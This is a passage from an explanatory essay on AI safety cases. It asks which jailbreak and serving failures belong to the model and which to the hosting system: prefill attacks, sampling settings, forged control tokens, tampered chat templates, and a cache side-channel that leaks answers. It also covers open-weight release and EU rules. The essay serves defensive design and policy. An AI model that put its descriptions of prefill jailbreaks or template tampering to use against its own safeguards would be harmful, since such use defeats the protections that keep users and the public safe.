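Research also becomes harder to reproduce without greedy decoding, though Larsen's results showed that even greedy decoding never guaranteed identical answers. OpenAI offered a seed option to make random sampling more repeatable, but promised only its best effort and has since deprecated the option. Researchers can compensate by collecting more answers. If a model complies 20% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate after n independent answers is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which is 4 percentage points with 100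 answers and 1 point with 1,600.

Companies are also retiring older hosted models that accept more settings. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, and OpenAI announced it would shut down GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23. Researchers will increasingly have to study sampling on open-weight models, without knowing how well the results apply to the strongest hosted ones.

A provider could keep the restrictions for the public and lift them for approved testers. Anthropic already lets researchers apply to use several retired models, and it offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations it has verified. Similar access to prefill and sampling settings would let outsiders look for weaknesses without giving everyone those controls again, though someone could steal or misuse an approved account. The provider could also publish its refusal rates at several settings, but outsiders could not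 check them.

Removing prefill probably gives enough protection to justify the inconvenience to ordinary developers. Safety is a weaker reason to remove sampling settings, because attackers can still retry. Howard and colleagues' proposed method could also preserve most refusals while letting users choose a high temperature. Withholding log-probabilities hides only limited details of a model, and it removes an inexpensive way for users to detect unannounced changes to the model.

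### Why removal can't protect open-weight models

These restrictions work only while the provider controls the software around the weights. Anyone who runs the weights can choose any temperature and prefill any answer. The developer of an open-weight model could supply a program that rejects unusual settings, but users could change that program or use another. They could also leave out a watermark that depends on sampling.

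OpenAI can therefore withhold control of temperature from users of GPT-6 Astra but not from people who download gpt-oss-120b. A company that hosts gpt-oss-120b could block prefill for its customers, but an attacker could download the same weights and use prefill anyway. The restrictions on a hosted model's service would likewise stop protecting it if someone stole its weights.

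## Which failures belong in the model's safety case and which in the serving system's?

An argument that a model is safe because its provider rejects prefill or fixes the temperature is about the service. A safety case should make this clear by listing the conditions the argument depends on.

### What a safety case contains

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defense standard, which requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For a language model, that environment includes the chat template, settings and filters around the weights.

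*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer has to support, for example that the yearly risk of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. Arguments break this claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports each of those. The scope lists the conditions and assumptions under which the case holds. It has to specify whether the developer will release the weights or offer access only through a service, and which later changes would require a new case.

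The defense against forged control tokens is a small example. The claim is that nobody who supplies only text can insert a real control token. The argument is that the encoder for messages cannot produce one. The evidence is the encoder's design and tests in which no disguised marker got through. The assumptions are that the server uses this encoder for every message and that no later program turns the finished prompt back into text and tokenizes it again. If either assumption is false, the evidence no longer supports the claim. The claim is also narrow, because imitation markers made of ordinary tokens can still mislead the model.

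Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer might use against catastrophic risks:

- The model isn't capable of causing the harm (inability).
- Outside measures would prevent it from doing so (control).
- The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness).
- Credible AI advisers judge the system safe (deference).

Their framework covers a whole deployment, including ordinary software and human staff. Before assessing the model's behavior, developers have to justify their assumptions about the deployment, for instance that outsiders can't get the weights.

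The most detailed example for misuse comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer who offers a capable AI assistant through a hosted service. The developer claims that the assistant doesn't raise a certain kind of risk above a threshold, and supports this with three smaller claims:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far in only one way, by helping inexperienced people along a particular route to harm.
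- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the service runs.

The example includes six safeguards: refusal training, identity checks, filters on requests and replies, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and rapid repairs. None of these directly concerns the tokenizer, the chat template or the sampling settings. But the case also requires that the safeguards in the test be no stronger than those in use, except for any that the developer tests separately. If testers use only a chat window but customers can also prefill answers, the test doesn't meet this requirement.

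Tests before release can't show that the server still uses the same template months later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists kinds of evidence including test results, comparisons with other systems, explanations of a model's internal workings, and records from real use. Records matter especially for the serving system because an operator can change it without changing the weights. A log of the template, settings and model version behind each reply would help show that the tested conditions still hold.

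Buhl and colleagues acknowledge criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of security, and there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. A seemingly complete argument about the weights could create that false sense of security if it left out how the service uses them.

### Whether safety belongs to a model or a system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can look like any other work email, with the harm in the linked web page, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse, such as email scanners, should be outside the model. They make an exception for a few kinds of content, such as sexual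 images of children, that are harmful however they are used.

Their argument is mainly about misuse that doesn't involve breaking a model's safeguards, and they think it applies less strongly to attacks such as prompt injection. Tampered templates support a similar conclusion for a different reason, because training can't teach a model to tell who wrote its system message.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its wider setting, so a general rule against either isn't helpful. The prefill results support this, since recovery training changed only the weights and still stopped most of the attacks on Llama 2.

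The opposite view is that developers should judge a model without any outside protection, because someone might steal the weights or the developer might release them. The inability argument is designed for this situation. Testers work out how someone with unrestricted access to the model could cause harm. They then give the model simpler tasks that it would have to manage before it could help cause that harm. The argument holds only if the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning meant to help it succeed.

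The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. The first is about what a model could do with every safeguard removed, which depends mainly on its weights, and the second is about whether a service will help someone cause harm, which depends on the whole system. A refusal rate is evidence only for the second claim, even though the refusals come from training, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with more training.

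Even a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends partly on the software around it. gpt-oss-120b, for example, did much worse at mathematics when prefilling made it answer without reasoning. A developer who tested dangerous abilities with reasoning off, or with the wrong template, could conclude that a capable model was harmless. These tests should therefore use the settings under which the model performs best, while refusal tests should use the ones that most help an attacker. Testers also can't try every tool that users might later connect to a model, as Clymer and colleagues point out in their 2024 framework.

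They expect developers to rely first on inability, then control, and later trustworthiness as models improve. A more capable model's safety case will therefore depend more on the software around its weights and on keeping those weights secure.

### Three questions for each failure

To decide which safety case should cover a failure, a developer can ask whether fixing it would change the weights or the software around them, who controls that part in this deployment, and what the other safety case assumes about that part.

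Forged control tokens, for example, belong in the serving system's case, because the fix is a different encoder and whoever runs the server chooses the encoder. The model's case can then assume that only the template creates control tokens. Imitation markers belong mainly in the model's case, since no encoder can remove every text that sounds like another speaker. The serving system's case should still assume that some imitations will succeed, so the system should limit what an agent can do without approval.

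The table applies these questions to the main failures. Where both cases are responsible, the last column gives an assumption for each.

| Failure | Main repair | Responsible case | What the other case assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual splits sent as token numbers | Re-tokenize each message | Serving system | The model receives canonical splits |
| Respelled words | Train on respellings; filter replies | Both | Model: filters miss some replies. Server: the model answers some requests |
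| Undertrained tokens | Retrain, or replace the tokens | Both | Model: replacements are in use. Server: they fit these weights |
| Filter and model read text differently | Normalize text; improve the filter | Serving system | Some disguised requests get through |
| Forged control tokens | Safe encoder for messages | Serving system | Only the template creates control tokens |
| Imitation of another speaker | Train the model to rank its sources | Model | The model obeys some imitations |
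| Tampered template | Verified template, run in a sandbox | Serving system | The template is the tested one |
| Harmful answers at some settings or after many attempts | Safer training; limits on settings and retries | Both | Model: limits hold. Server: rare failures remain |
| Prefill | Recovery training; reject prefill | Both | Model: some prefills may arrive. Server: refusals may fail after one |
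| Output format with no room for refusal | Always allow a refusal | Serving system | The model can refuse |
| Output probabilities reveal the last layer | Restrict logit bias | Serving system | The weights stay secret |
| Answers that don't stop | Limits on tokens and spending | Serving system | Something outside the weights ends the answer |
| Weights altered to use more tokens | Restore the original weights; monitor token counts | Both | Model: the weights are the tested ones. Server: their origin is known |
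| Unannounced changes | Record versions; repeat tests | Serving system | The tested combination is still in use |
| Cache traces reveal answers | Change the software, operating system or processor settings | Serving system | Other programs can't observe the output |

Listing a failure in both safety cases creates a risk that each team will rely on the other to prevent it. The people who train the model might accept failures on respelled requests because they expect a filter to catch them, while the people who run the service might choose a weak filter because the model usually refuses. Natanzi and Tang warn that separate defenses rarely combine well.

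Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model answers 10% of them. Only 1% of requests get past both if the failures are independent, but 10% do if both fail on the same requests. Geh and colleagues found that the unusual token splits that weakened refusals also got more requests past two filters. Developers should therefore test the filter and model together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

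The assumptions also limit how much better training can help. Let H be a harmful reply and S the event that the serving system keeps to the tested conditions. Then

P(H) ≤ P(H | S) + P(not S).

A harmful reply occurs either under the tested conditions or outside them, so its probability is at most the model's failure rate under those conditions plus the rate at which the server departs from them. Suppose a model answers one harmful request in 10,000 under the tested conditions, and the server departs from them on one request in 1,000. The risk is then at most 0.0001 + 0.001, or 0.0011. Making the model ten times safer lowers this limit only to 0.00101, while making the server ten times more reliable lowers it to 0.0002.

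The calculation works for accidents but not for deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds a way to send prefills will use it on every request, so P(not S) is close to 1 for that attacker, even if the server behaves correctly for nearly everyone else. A safety case should therefore rely where possible on a mechanism that works for every input, such as an encoder that can't produce control tokens.

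### A leak that no retraining could repair

Some failures don't depend on what the model has learned. Weiss and colleagues showed in *Detokenization Leaks* that another program on the same computer can partly reconstruct a local model's answers, because converting tokens into text leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory.

In tests that combined real cache measurements with existing conversations, a judging model rated 57% to 87% of the reconstructed general answers as having the same meaning as the originals. The range was 60% to 93% for medical conversations and 49% to 96% for computer code. On a live agent called OpenClaw, where only the opening of each answer was measured, the rate was 30.1%, compared with 61.6% for openings in the closest laboratory test.

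The judge may have been lenient. One reconstruction turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about bacteria and fungi, and the judge still counted it as a success. But other reconstructions matched the original word for word, so the leak is real even if the percentages are too high.

Retraining can't repair it because any answer has to become text for the user to read. The rates were lower for Llama 3 than for Phi-3-mini, probably because of its larger vocabulary, but Llama 3 still leaked. Weiss and colleagues discuss repairs only to the software, operating system or processor. Turning off the feature that lets two programs share a processor core would block the attack, but could slow the processor by 25% to 35%. Regularly restarting the model or rearranging its lookup table would only make the attack take more work.

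This failure doesn't weaken refusals, so private answers could be exposed even if a safety case about misuse is sound. Natanzi and Tang argue that developers should assess privacy across the whole application, because leaks from weights, logs and stored documents need different fixes.

### The same model, hosted and released

The 2025 example case includes a way to calculate how much protection the safeguards give, which also shows what happens when they disappear. Let a be the number of serious attempts at harm each year, D the expected damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The yearly risk is

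R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

A developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards lower this risk by making people spend longer on the same work. If someone makes Q successful requests a day without safeguards, and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past them, then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt (all the numbers here are invented). Each has a 5% chance of success after getting 200 answers from the assistant, and no chance with fewer. Without safeguards, they get ten answers a day and finish in 20 days. Half are willing to work that long, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year, or one every four years.

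On the hosted service, getting past the safeguards takes an extra 0.2 days per request, so the 200 answers take 60 days. Only 5% of people are willing to continue that long. The expected number falls to 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025 a year, or one every 40 years. If the developer's limit is 0.05 a year, the service passes.

Suppose the provider adds an option to prefill answers, and this cuts the extra time to 0.01 days per request. The work then takes 22 days, and 48% of people are willing to do it. The expected number rises to 0.24, nearly as high as with no safeguards, although the weights haven't changed. A change to one serving option can therefore require a new safety case.

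If the developer releases the weights, people can remove the safeguards, and the estimate returns to at least 0.25. It could go higher if users fine-tune the model for the harmful task or connect it to better tools. The table shows how releasing the weights affects the assumptions behind the hosted service's safety case.

| Assumption | On the hosted service | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prefill answers | The provider rejects prefill | Lapses |
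| Sampling stays within the tested range | The provider sets the limits | Lapses |
| Filters check requests and replies | The provider runs them | Lapses; operators can leave them out |
| Messages can't create control tokens | The provider chooses the encoder | Holds only where the operator uses a safe one |
| The template is the tested one | The provider controls updates | Holds only where the operator verifies it |
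| Repeat offenders lose access | The provider bans accounts | Lapses for people who run the model themselves |
| The developer can repair or withdraw the model | The provider changes the service | Lapses for existing copies |
| The weights are the original ones | The provider protects them | Holds only for unmodified copies |
| The model lacks a certain dangerous ability | Depends on capability tests | Holds only if the tests allowed for fine-tuning and new tools |

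It matters whether the developer can withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues simulated a hosted service in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer who promised to respond within one month had enough time. They warn that this approach wouldn't work for harms that take only a few days. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw existing copies.

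Releasing the weights also changes which failures matter. The model's width and last layer are no longer secret, so restricting logit bias to protect them is pointless. Users can keep one copy and know that nobody has changed it, which customers of a hosted model can't be sure of. But people who run the model on their own computers may be exposed to the cache leak, and controls on the developer's service can't prevent that.

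The 2025 case doesn't cover open-weight models, but it mentions another argument for them, that a model might improve society's defenses more than it increases the danger, for example by finding and repairing software flaws. That argument would need its own evidence, which refusal rates from a hosted service wouldn't provide.

### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

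The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of models, not of AI systems. But its introduction says these providers should also consider the software around a model, where reasonably foreseeable, because it can affect how well the safeguards work. In effect, the code combines the two views of where safety belongs.

Several of the code's requirements resemble parts of a safety case. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. A provider that hosts its model could include theft of the weights or the return of prefill among these conditions.

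The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. Possible reasons include major changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The code requires the report to include the system prompt but doesn't name chat templates, tokenizers or sampling settings. A company could reasonably treat these as part of the surrounding software. The code would be better if it listed them, since a refusal rate means little without them.

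Safeguards also have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. This standard is harder to meet for open weights, because an attacker can fine-tune them freely. Once the company publishes the weights, it no longer has to protect them from theft, but it still has to show that the risk is acceptable without that protection.

Companies also have their own safety frameworks, and the code requires signatories to maintain one. Buhl and colleagues describe such a framework as a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing risk, while a safety case applies to a single system. In 2024, the published frameworks mostly set levels of dangerous capability at which a company would need stronger safeguards. A safety case that relies on the framework also has to explain why following it makes the particular system safe. For a hosted model,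 that explanation has to cover the serving software as well as the capability tests.

### When several companies share the work

One company can train a model, a second can convert it into a smaller file, a third can host it, and a fourth can build a shopping assistant with it. If a tampered chat template makes the assistant steal card details, the first company's weights may still be as safe as its tests showed.

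PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, under European rules, the original provider keeps the duties that apply to a model when another company builds it into a product, unless the provider has explicitly excluded the EU market. A provider that puts its model into its own product must meet the rules for both models and systems.

Companies that alter someone else's model usually don't take over its provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Replacing a template or turning off a filter uses no training computation, and light fine-tuning that removes refusals would also fall far below the threshold. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to how much a change affects safety.

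The threshold saves small companies from having to assess a whole model after a minor adjustment. But in the shopping example, the rules for models therefore don't make the company that converted the file responsible as a new provider. Rules for AI systems, other laws or a contract might still require someone to check the template.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* more closely matches how these failures occur. It identifies the groups in the supply chain that are mainly responsible for each of its principles, and accounts for organizations that have several roles. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

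In the shopping example, each company could be responsible for what it controls. The developer should publish a signed template and tokenizer, and the settings it used in its refusal tests. The company that converts the model should list every change and repeat the tests. The host should verify the template, keep control tokens out of messages, and set limits on retries and answer length. The company that builds the assistant should limit what it can buy without the customer's approval, since the host can't know which purchases are reasonable.

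Each company also needs to know when another's assumptions change. The shopping company could require its host to give notice before changing the weights, template, filters or default settings. It could also monitor log-probabilities where the host provides them, but monitoring would detect a change only after it had reached customers.
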